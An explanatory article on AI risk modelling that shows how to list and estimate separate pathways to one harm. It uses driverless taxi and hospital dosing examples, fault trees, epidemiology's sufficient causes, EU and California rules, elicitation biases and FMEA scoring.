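# Estimating the likelihood of different pathways to the same AI-caused harm, and choosing safeguards by them

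## How one harm can be reached by several pathways

People who assess the risks of an AI system often start from one bad outcome and work out the different pathways that could lead to it. Estimating how likely each pathway is helps them decide which protections are worth building and which can wait. Nuclear engineers have worked like this since the 1970s, but the methods are still new for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on five research traditions, including reactor safety and cybersecurity, and find that none is enough by itself.

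A driverless taxi could hit a pedestrian at a crossing for several reasons. The software that interprets the camera images might miss the person. The map might be out of date and leave out the crossing, so the car arrives too fast to stop. Or the software might work correctly but the brakes fail. The injury is the same in each case. Similarly, a hospital patient can get the same wrong drug dose because the model erred, the record was wrong or the ordering software failed.

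A city deciding whether to license driverless taxis wants to know how often they will hit people, and the cause hardly matters to it. The company needs a figure for each cause, so that its engineers can choose between retraining the camera software, buying more up-to-date maps and fitting a second braking circuit. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the fleet has 100 collisions in some period: 60 from missed pedestrians, 30 from bad maps and 10 from failed brakes. In the next period, better software cuts the collisions from missed pedestrians to 20, but new roadworks raise those from bad maps to 70. The total is still 100, so the city has no new reason to reconsider the licence, but the company should now put most of its safety budget into maps.

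Likelihood estimates for each pathway can also mislead if nobody adds them up. If the camera, map and brake teams each judge the risk from their own pathway tolerable, nobody may notice that the total risk is too high.

The total share of people harmed can even be zero when every pathway harms some people. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment affects health both directly and through something it changes in the body, such as toxicity. In half the population, the direct effect makes people worse off and the indirect effect makes up for it. In the other half, the reverse happens. Under the paper's definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, people are harmed only if they do worse than they would have without the treatment. Nobody does, so the total share harmed is zero, but each effect alone harms half the population.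 Pathways to a collision don't cancel out like this, but the example shows that repairing a system one part at a time can cause harm. Blocking only the indirect effect would leave half the population with a harmful direct effect and nothing to offset it.

### The basic terms

The *harm* is the single bad outcome being assessed. A usable definition specifies what happens, to whom, how badly and over what period, such as "within the next year, one of this company's taxis hits a pedestrian in this city, who then needs hospital treatment". If the harm is defined loosely, as "an AI accident" for example, two assessors can give very different likelihoods and both be right.

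A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a model's capability, fault or tendency. Camera software that is bad at spotting people in dark clothes is a hazard, but it hurts nobody while the taxi is parked. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at hazards. Developers measure what a model can do and treat the score as the risk, when it is only one input to a risk estimate. This criticism seems right, because a model that can write malicious code does no damage until someone asks for the code, gets past the model's refusals and finds a computer to attack.

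A *pathway* is one sequence of events that is enough to cause the harm, and each event in it is a *step*. A *barrier* is a check or protection already in place that must fail for the pathway to continue. Suppose the taxi also has a radar that triggers an emergency stop without using the camera. For the camera pathway to cause the harm, a pedestrian must be on the crossing, the software must miss the pedestrian, and the emergency stop must fail. The radar also protects against bad maps, but not against failed brakes, because the emergency stop relies on the brakes.

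*Likelihood* is how often assessors expect a pathway to end in harm, expressed as a probability or as a frequency per use or per year. Safety engineers usually combine likelihood with severity and call the result "risk", a definition that Touzet and colleagues take from an international guide for writers of safety standards. If the harm is defined at a specific severity, every pathway to it has the same severity, and assessors only need to compare likelihoods.

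The harm occurs if every step of at least one pathway happens. A safeguard that reliably blocks one step therefore blocks that whole pathway, even if nobody understands the other steps well, but it leaves the other pathways open. An assessor who forgets a step will overestimate the likelihood of that pathway, while one who forgets a whole pathway will underestimate the likelihood of the harm.

The probability of each step in a pathway is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The radar may work on nearly every approach to a crossing, but its probability of failure should be estimated only for approaches where the camera has already missed somebody. Those include cases where both sensors have difficulty detecting the person, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

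### Sufficient causes

Epidemiologists have a model of disease with the same structure, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease and contains nothing superfluous. Each member of the set is a component cause. In their example, a head injury damages someone's balance, and years later that person breaks a hip falling on an icy path that has no handrail. Without the ice, or with a handrail, the hip might not have broken.

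A disease usually has many sufficient causes, which are sets of factors that together produce it. The educational note *Types of causes* gives the example of a younger woman whose heart attack may result from a set that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack with neither. The review *Unraveling Causality* describes the sufficient-cause model as a way to answer "why does it happen?" and the counterfactual model as a way to answer "what if?". Listing the pathways to a harm answers the first question, but estimating how many cases a safeguard would prevent means answering the second, and the estimates for different safeguards don't add up as people expect.

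Rothman and Greenland show this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year):

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. If they had not smoked, it would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142%.

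Assuming that neither habit protects anybody, the 12 cases can be split by what they needed. One would have happened anyway, two needed drinking but not smoking, three needed smoking but not drinking, and six needed both. Stopping the smoking would prevent 3 + 6 = 9 cases, and stopping the drinking would prevent 2 + 6 = 8. The six appear in both counts because either change would have prevented them. The shares attributed to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. *The causal pie model* retells an illustration of Rothman's in which a lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%.

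In the 1970s a group at the US National Institutes of Health proposed, in a widely circulated but unpublished paper, that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that far less than 40% was left over for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. The 40% may still have been too high, but the subtraction couldn't show that. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. If human error contributed to 80% of a system's incidents, the model may still have contributed to more than 20%, since many incidents may need both a wrong output and a person who accepts it.

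In the taxi fleet, the pathway shares of 60%, 30% and 10% add up to 100% because each collision came about in one way, but the shares of collisions that each fix would have prevented add up to 190%. Perfect camera software would have prevented 60 of the 100 collisions, perfect maps 30 and perfect brakes 10. A radar stop that never failed would have prevented 90, because it is part of both the camera and map pathways. In epidemiology, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* similarly gets shares that total 100% by giving weights to classes of sufficient causes rather than to separate exposures.

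In the table of cancer rates, smoking adds 3 cases among people who don't drink (from 1 to 4) and 9 among people who do (from 3 to 12). The tobacco is the same in both groups, but the other causes it combines with to produce cancer are more common among drinkers. Rothman and Greenland stress that the strength of any cause depends on how common the causes it combines with are. So if a customer switches off a check that used to catch an AI model's errors, the harm from those errors can triple while the error rate stays the same. A developer who tests only the model will not see the increase.

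For the same reason, two honest observers can blame different causes for the same outcome. Rothman and Greenland describe fowl that grow yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn and concludes that diet causes the trait. Likewise, a company that runs several AI models on the same poor records will tend to blame a model, while one that runs a single model on both good and bad records will tend to blame the records.

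### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers draw pathways in two standard ways. One is a fault tree, which works back from the harm. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what could have directly caused it, then what could have caused each of those events, and continues down to events simple enough to estimate. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must happen. For the taxi, an OR gate under the collision joins the camera, map and brake branches, and an AND gate in the camera branch joins the software's miss to the radar's failure. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough for the harm. These are very nearly Rothman's sufficient causes. Each corresponds to a pathway, except that a basic fault tree doesn't record the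 order of events.

An event tree works forward from a first event, through the success or failure of each barrier. For example, the first event might be that a car's camera software misses a pedestrian. The radar stop may then halt the car. If it doesn't, either the pedestrian jumps clear or the car hits them. Each branch gets a probability that assumes the earlier branches happened, and each end point gets a frequency, including the harmless ones. The harmless end points help with checking the estimates, because a company should see many more near misses than collisions. But an event tree covers only what can follow from its first event, so collisions that begin with a brake failure need another tree.

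Both diagrams owe much of their reputation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale application of the two methods to the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system, though the methods were not invented for it. In a reactor, the first event might be a loss of coolant. The event tree then traces how the safety systems and operators respond, and a fault tree for each safety system can give the probability that that system will fail.

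Jackson and colleagues doubt that the methods carry over to AI without much adaptation, because the methods depend on analysts being able to name most of the failures in advance. Reactor engineers can come close to that. A language model used for almost anything can fail in ways that nobody wrote down, and its wrong answers may look like right ones. The objection is much weaker for a narrow system with a fixed job, such as one that brakes for pedestrians.

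### Who asks for this analysis of AI

The European Union makes the most explicit demand, but only of developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and officials have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers can meet these rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, or they can show compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

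Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to develop scenarios for each "systemic risk" (Measure 2.2), model the risk (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). They must cover four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The glossary entry for systemic risk modelling includes "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". After a serious incident, signatories must also report the chain of events that led to it.

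Signatories can largely choose their own method. They must use "state of the art" modelling, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, without naming a technique. Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. An estimate may be a probability distribution or a score such as "moderate". Although signatories must specify pathways, under Measure 3.4 they need only estimate the probability of the risk, without a separate figure for each pathway. A company could therefore do everything in these measures and still be unable to tell which pathway most needs a new protection.

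Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. This duty was due to apply in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management systems among the postponed duties. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products.

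Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The developers mostly decide for themselves how to assess the risk. Analysts for a California Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

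That may change. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks of developers, among other things. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

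## Listing the pathways and keeping them distinct

The EU's Code of Practice leaves companies to choose how to specify pathways. The published methods differ mostly in whether they work back from the harm or forward from its possible sources. A careful assessor does both, because each search turns up pathways that the other misses.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant reads patients' records and drafts medication orders. A clinician checks and signs each draft, software sends the signed order to the pharmacy, and a pharmacist checks the dose again before releasing the drug.

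### From one harm to a list of pathways

The hospital's assessors start by defining the harm as a seriously wrong dose reaching a patient within the next year. A dose is seriously wrong if a pharmacist would expect it to injure that patient, so it counts even if the patient turns out to be unharmed. They include only orders that the assistant drafted. Nurses may also measure out a correct order wrongly, but that would happen without the assistant, so the assessors leave those errors to another assessment.

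Next they choose the unit of exposure, which means deciding whether to state likelihoods per order, per patient or per year. They choose one drafted order, because otherwise a ward that doubled its orders would seem less safe. Every pathway needs the same unit, because nobody can compare a chance per order with a chance per year without knowing how many orders there are in a year. For deliberate attacks the natural unit is an attempt, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

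Then the assessors work back from the harm, asking at each point what must have happened just before. For a wrong dose that reached the patient, this gives three pathways. In all three, the pharmacist missed the error. In the first, the software link altered the order on its way to the pharmacy. In the other two, the order was already wrong when the clinician signed it, because the clinician missed an error in the draft. The draft was wrong either because the model erred or because the model followed a wrong record.

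After that they work forward from each hazard, asking what could follow. One hazard is an out-of-date weight in a patient's record. The model calculates the dose from the old weight. The clinician checks the draft against the record and finds that they agree, and so does the pharmacist, who uses the same record. The backward search had already found this pathway, but only the forward search showed how weak both checks are against it.

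*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls the two searches backward and forward chaining. It recommends using both, partly because the backward search, which starts from real harms, helps assessors judge how complete the forward search is.

When the assessors compare the two lists, they find the same pathways under different names. People working backwards tend to name a pathway after the last thing that failed ("pharmacist missed an overdose"), and people working forwards tend to name it after the first ("model confused milligrams and micrograms"). Both entries describe one pathway, so the assessors merge them. If an entry is on only one list, either the other search was careless or the entry doesn't lead to the harm, and the assessors should find out which.

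They also merge entries that differ only in detail. An old weight and a wrong kidney test result are both errors in the record, and the same checks have to catch them. Finally, the assessors add an unlisted remainder for pathways that nobody has thought of. The finished list is short:

| Pathway | What goes wrong first | Clinician's check | Pharmacist's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The record is right, but the model drafts a wrong dose | Misses it | Misses it |
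| B | The record is wrong, and the model drafts a dose to match | Misses it | Misses it |
| C | The signed order is right, but the software link alters the dose | Comes too early to help | Misses it |
| Unlisted remainder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Sometimes the record is wrong and the model also errs. To avoid counting these cases twice, the assessors file each one under the earliest error that alone would have made the dose seriously wrong.

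### Where candidate pathways come from

A few people who know the hospital could draw up that table in an afternoon. For a general-purpose model, asking "what could go wrong?" produces mostly the risks people already discuss, so researchers have devised more systematic ways to search for risks.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors start with the AI system and go through its capabilities, its domain knowledge (biology or computer security, for example), its "affordances" (the inputs, access and surroundings that let it act) and the "impact domains" where harm could occur, such as people's bodies or a country's infrastructure. They take each item in turn, hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible if that item reaches its highest plausible level. For the hospital's assistant, one question about access would be what happens if it can send orders to the pharmacy without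 a signature. Assessors can then look at pairs of items, because a capability may be dangerous only when combined with a certain kind of access.

They must also consider harm from things the system does well, not just from its errors. Looking only for model errors would have missed Pathway B, in which the model's arithmetic is correct.

Wisakanto and colleagues say they chose breadth over depth in this search, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". They warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples supplied and so overlook harms that fit none of them. Murray and colleagues think the method yields a systematic but "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios.

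The categories also overlap on purpose, so that fewer hazards are missed. The overlap matters little within the method, which reports the highest risk level in each group of items and doesn't add the scenarios up. But anyone who adds up the likelihoods of its scenarios must merge the duplicates first.

Murray and colleagues list possible cyberattacks by crossing types of attacker with types of target and types of attack. There are five levels of attacker, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the attack types from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers favour those that are common in past data and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. From the rest, they choose scenarios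 in which language models would matter most, whether by making attackers more skilled, by letting them attack more often or by making something new possible. Cybersecurity experts check the chosen scenarios.

A grid makes it hard to forget a combination by accident, but it can still miss pathways that don't fit its three headings or that are pruned. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios. For example, past data would give no reason to keep a combination in which a new kind of attacker (an AI agent) uses a new kind of attack (an AI worm) on a new target (driverless cars). They think the bias may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead, and novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over that time. That argument is reasonable for a forecast that is redone every year, but weak for choosing a safeguard that takes three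 years to build. The grid also assumes an attacker, so it would have missed all three of the hospital's pathways, none of which involves one.

Incident reports describe pathways that have already happened. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms using more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. Three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. For example, Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected customer numbers, which saved the company money but left staff with schedules that changed at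 short notice.

The first cases were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then classified 200 random incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. One incident can involve several mechanisms; Hospital Pathway A, for instance, requires an AI failure and two failures of human oversight. The mechanisms therefore work better as a checklist of the kinds of steps a pathway can contain than as a list of pathways.

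Incident reports also leave gaps. The database relies on journalists, so it has too many attention-grabbing cases and probably too few integration harms. It can't easily include harms that build up without a distinct incident, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Hoffmann also counts something as AI harm only if the AI system's behaviour is directly linked to it. Under that rule, Pathway C might never enter an AI database, because the assistant did nothing wrong. The hospital would have to look for such cases in its ordinary records of medication errors and software faults.

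Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a pathway for each of six widely discussed risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then uses flowcharts to show the steps between these and where protections could go.

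The format makes it easy to spot a vague worry. For conflict between states racing to develop AI, Chin can say only that the event "could be triggered by any event", which leaves an assessor with nothing to estimate. But the format doesn't help an assessor find other pathways. Chin gives one scenario for each risk, says that other plausible scenarios may exist, and assigns no probabilities. If the hospital stopped after one flowchart, it would probably have only Pathway A.

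For a narrow system such as the hospital's, searching backwards and forwards and then reading old incident reports should find most of the important pathways. A developer of a general-purpose model needs both the broader search through the system's properties and a grid for attacks. For any system, it makes sense to combine methods with different starting points, because two teams that both begin from the model's capabilities will tend to overlook the same faulty record.

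### Telling two pathways apart

Two candidates are one pathway if they follow the same steps up to the harm. "The model confuses units" and "the clinician trusts the assistant too much" often describe the same sequence of events, though they may sound like rival explanations. An overdose in a child and an overdose in an adult also belong to one pathway if the steps are the same.

Candidate pathways that differ are worth separating only if a different safeguard would stop each one. Hoffmann uses this reasoning to distinguish harm by design from misuse. An app built to make fake nude pictures of real people can produce the same picture as a general image generator that a user misuses. A government can ban the app, but for the general image generator it makes more sense for the developer to restrict what the model will produce.

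Two pathways are separate if some practical safeguard would stop one and leave the other open, even if another safeguard would stop both. The taxi's camera and map pathways had a safeguard in common, and a perfect pharmacist's check would stop all three of the hospital's pathways. The hospital's pathways are still separate because a more accurate model would help only with Pathway A, confirming the patient's weight before drafting would help only with B, and comparing the order the clinician sent with the one the pharmacy received would help only with C.

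Investigators also need to be able to tell afterwards which pathway a case followed, or nobody can check the separate estimates against experience. Outsiders couldn't tell whether 48 of Hoffmann's 200 random incidents were harm by design or misuse, because they couldn't see which AI model was involved or what its developer had intended. Car crashes pose a similar problem. The US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the automated driving system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. An investigator who knew only who had control at impact would blame the driver.

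In the hospital, evidence of which pathway caused an overdose can disappear within hours. Suppose a patient receives an overdose because the record contains an old weight, and a nurse then corrects the weight. Anyone who opens the record the next day will see a correct weight and a wrong dose, and will blame the model, mistaking Pathway B for Pathway A. To prevent this, the hospital needs to save copies of what the model read, the draft, the signed order and the order the pharmacy received.

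If two pathways need different safeguards but investigators can't tell them apart, assessors should still list them separately, because the purpose of the list is to help choose safeguards. They can estimate the combined likelihood of the two pathways from incident data, use judgement to split it between them, and note what evidence would settle the split.

### How finely to divide a pathway

Assessors could divide any step into smaller ones, such as splitting "the clinician misses the error" into "opens the order but skims it", "reads the dose but doesn't work it out" and others. In engineering, analysts stop dividing when they reach the failure of single components, according to the tutorial *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. A clinician's attention has no components in that sense, so assessors need another reason to stop.

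Murray and colleagues give several reasons for splitting a step into smaller ones. A smaller step is easier to estimate, because an expert doesn't have to weigh several factors at once. It may also correspond to a single test of an AI model's abilities, since such tests usually measure something narrow. And it can show which part of the pathway holds the attacker back, and so where a protection or more research would help most. For example, they separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes because language models could raise either, by tempting more people to try or by letting each attacker work faster.

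Murray and colleagues also give reasons for not dividing a step further. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed by any route. If the assessor divides the step into particular routes, the estimate omits any route not listed. Experts may also picture different mechanisms when they estimate the smaller steps, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. Adding detail also takes time. Even at the level of detail that Murray and colleagues chose, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question.

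Their rule is to keep splitting a pathway until an expert can estimate each step and the steps capture the different ways AI could affect it. They don't split a step if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. If the hospital has slipped dummy errors into draft orders and counted how many its clinicians caught, it should use that count and treat the clinician's check as one step. It should split the check only if it is considering a safeguard that acts on one part of it, such as a screen that shows the dose next to the normal range.

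A pathway should never include a step that makes the harm more likely but isn't necessary for it. For example, a busy night shift makes a missed error more likely, but clinicians miss errors on quiet days too. A pathway should also never include a step that repeats an earlier one under a new name, such as "the clinician trusts the assistant too much" followed by "the clinician misses the error". The likelihood of a pathway comes from multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so both mistakes make the harm look rarer than it is. If a step has a probability of 1 in 10 and the assessor enters it twice, the pathway will look ten times less likely than it is.

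### How the list changes the estimates

How assessors divide up a list also affects the numbers that people later assign to its entries. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 1978, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) retell in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw one without battery, fuel and other engine problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

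People who saw the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems" and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief combined. The second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they only doubled the original 7.8. They assigned roughly four fifths of the missing share to the three remaining branches, so batteries, fuel and other engine problems seemed much more important to them than to the first group.

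The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches. A warning didn't help much either. The instructions told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but the students still gave "all other problems" far too small a share.

In a second study, people who saw the cut-down trees also gave a lower overall probability of a car failing to start. This is worrying for anyone assessing a new technology. If the hospital's assessors had never thought of Pathway B, they would probably have given most of its share to A and C, and also judged wrong doses to be rarer than they are. They might then have paid for a better model that did little good.

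A branch also seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches, according to the abstract of the 1978 paper, *Fault Trees*. Adding detail within the tree had only small effects. Fox and Clemen (2005) found more generally that estimates tend to drift towards equal shares among the categories people see. Somebody who knows nothing about the hospital and sees A, B, C and "other" will lean towards giving each a quarter. If the assessors split A into unit errors and mixed-up drug names, that person will see five entries and lean towards giving each about a fifth. The model's share then drifts from a quarter towards two fifths, although nobody has learned anything about the model.

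People with an interest in the result can easily influence it through how they divide the list of pathways. A company that sells AI models, for example, could list "model error" once and divide staff mistakes into six entries, all of them accurate. Readers of an assessment should therefore ask who divided the list, and whether they did so before or after seeing any estimates.

Psychologists disagree about why people neglect causes that are missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where one category ends, and file a missing cause under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

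Each explanation suggests a remedy. The assessors can ask every expert to write down pathways before seeing the official list, which helps bring missing causes to mind. Precise definitions reduce ambiguity, which is why Pathway A in the hospital's table begins with a correct record. If experts trust the list too much, the assessors can show them real incidents that an earlier version left out, which should be more convincing than a general warning.

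The assessors can also ask how often each pathway occurs per order, rather than asking for shares of 100, so that a forgotten pathway's share isn't spread over the others. This is only a partial fix, because the short trees also lowered people's estimates of the total. If the hospital has a count of past wrong doses, that gives a total that doesn't depend on the list. They can also give two groups of experts the same pathways grouped in different ways. If the answers differ greatly, the grouping is producing much of the result. The evidence that lists distort estimates is stronger than the evidence for any of these remedies, so it seems wise to use more than one.

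### How large to make the unlisted remainder

Models of this kind normally include a term for unlisted causes. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with probabilities attached, this "leak" term is the chance that the outcome occurs although none of the listed causes has produced it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important and that they haven't included every path, but they set it to zero to keep their first models simple. That is understandable in a demonstration, but zero is almost certainly too low for an assessment that someone will act on.

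The car experiments show why assessors shouldn't just ask experts how likely "everything else" is. Past incidents give a better starting point. Assessors can draw up the list of pathways from half of their incident reports, then count how many of the other half fit no pathway on it. They can also use a statistical rule of thumb, the Good–Turing estimate, for the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It is the share of past incidents that are the only one of their kind. If 100 reports include 5 such incidents, the chance is about 5%.

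Both methods work only if the pathways on the list are reasonably specific. Hoffmann describes the six mechanisms as covering the pathways found in the incident database. But almost anything fits categories as broad as "AI failures" and "integration harm", so the mechanisms may cover the database only because they are so broad.

The hospital has a harder problem, because its assistant is new and has had no incidents yet. The hospital can begin with wrong doses under the old ordering system and near misses from a trial of the new one. It should then raise the resulting estimate, because the assistant may bring failures that the old system could not have. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. The size of the buffer is a matter of judgement, and the assessors should write down their reasons so that others can challenge them.

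Assessors should also reconsider the remainder after a surprise. Suppose a wrong dose reaches a patient by a route that isn't on the list, and the assessors add the route as Pathway D. Unless the new pathway came out of a thorough new search, they should usually keep the remainder the same or raise it, rather than subtract Pathway D's likelihood from it. One unknown pathway is now known, but the earlier search missed it and may have missed others.

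## Choosing a scale for likelihood

With the list finished, the hospital's assessors have to choose how to record each pathway's likelihood. A *likelihood score* is any mark they give it. Four kinds are common, and they support different decisions:

| Kind of score | Example | What it can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Unlikely" | Whether a pathway deserves a closer look |
| Rank | 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Which pathway to look at first |
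| Band | Between 10 and 100 per million orders | Which pathways are rare enough to wait |
| Probability or frequency | About 40 per million orders, probably between 15 and 100 | Which safeguard prevents most harm, and whether the total is under a limit |

An assessor can convert a probability to a band or a word later, but can't recover the probability from the word. Ranks lose nearly as much information, because they give only an order. A pathway ranked 4 is more likely than one ranked 2, but it may be twice or a thousand times as likely. Bands keep some of the numerical information. Touzet and colleagues call methods that attach numbers to categories "semi-quantitative". Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots likelihood against impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

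*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defends ranks because precise scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, while a ranking gives only the order of harms, not the distances between them. The argument is about severity, where it is persuasive, because nobody can say how many times worse a ruined reputation is than a broken arm. But likelihood has a natural unit. An estimate of 40 wrong doses per million orders may be badly wrong, but the hospital can check it by counting wrong doses, which it can't do for a bare rank of 3.

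### What people understand by "unlikely"

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probability they thought was conveyed by sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Readers who could look up these definitions still tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Another group, which saw the range printed beside the word every time, gave answers closer to the definitions.

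Word scales also distinguish poorly between small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would apply both to one seriously wrong dose in every 200 orders, which would be a scandal, and to one in every 10 million, which might be tolerable. An assessor who writes "low" or "very low", as Anthropic does in its risk reports, should therefore give a probability range beside the word.

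### Multiplying ranks

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a popular method that scores likelihood with ranks. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that three quarters of 62 studies used it. A team lists the ways each part of a process can fail and gives each failure three ranks, usually from 1 to 10. Occurrence is how often the failure happens, and severity is how bad the result is. Detectability is how likely the checks are to miss the failure, so a 10 means they almost certainly will. The team multiplies the three ranks to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

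Two invented cases show what can go wrong. Suppose a team ranks occurrence from 1 (1 in 100,000 orders) to 5 (1 in 10), and detectability from 1 (the checks miss 1 in 10,000) to 5 (they miss nearly all). Each step up either scale multiplies the rate by ten. Both faults below lead to the same harm, so severity doesn't affect the comparison.

| | How often it occurs | How often the checks miss it | Ranks multiplied | Wrong doses per million orders |
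|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault X | 1 in 10 (rank 5) | 1 in 10,000 (rank 1) | 5 | 10 |
| Fault Y | 1 in 10,000 (rank 2) | 1 in 100 (rank 3) | 6 | 1 |

Fault Y gets the higher number, although it causes a tenth as many wrong doses. The ranks on these scales work like exponents, so the team should have added them. Adding gives 6 for X and 5 for Y, which puts them in the right order. But adding works only if every step on both scales multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and we can seldom be sure of that with real scales.

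In the second case, the hospital can afford to make one of the two faults ten times rarer. Repairing X would prevent 9 wrong doses per million orders, while repairing Y would prevent 0.9. But repairing X lowers its occurrence rank from 5 to 4 and its product from 5 to 4, while repairing Y lowers its rank from 2 to 1 and its product from 6 to 3. The larger drop in the product makes repairing Y seem to achieve three times as much as repairing X.

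### FMEA of an AI system

The Radiation Planning Assistant, a cancer treatment tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines tumours and organs on a patient's scan (called contouring) and then plans the radiation beams. Three teams have applied FMEA to it.

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) gave its highest score, 504, to software misplacing the point at which the beams aim. When the team rescored everything with a quality assurance programme in place, the mean fell from 91 to 68 and the maximum from 504 to 315. A second team found 290 possible failures, 126 of them specific to automation, and lowered the scores by simplifying the interface and improving the training.

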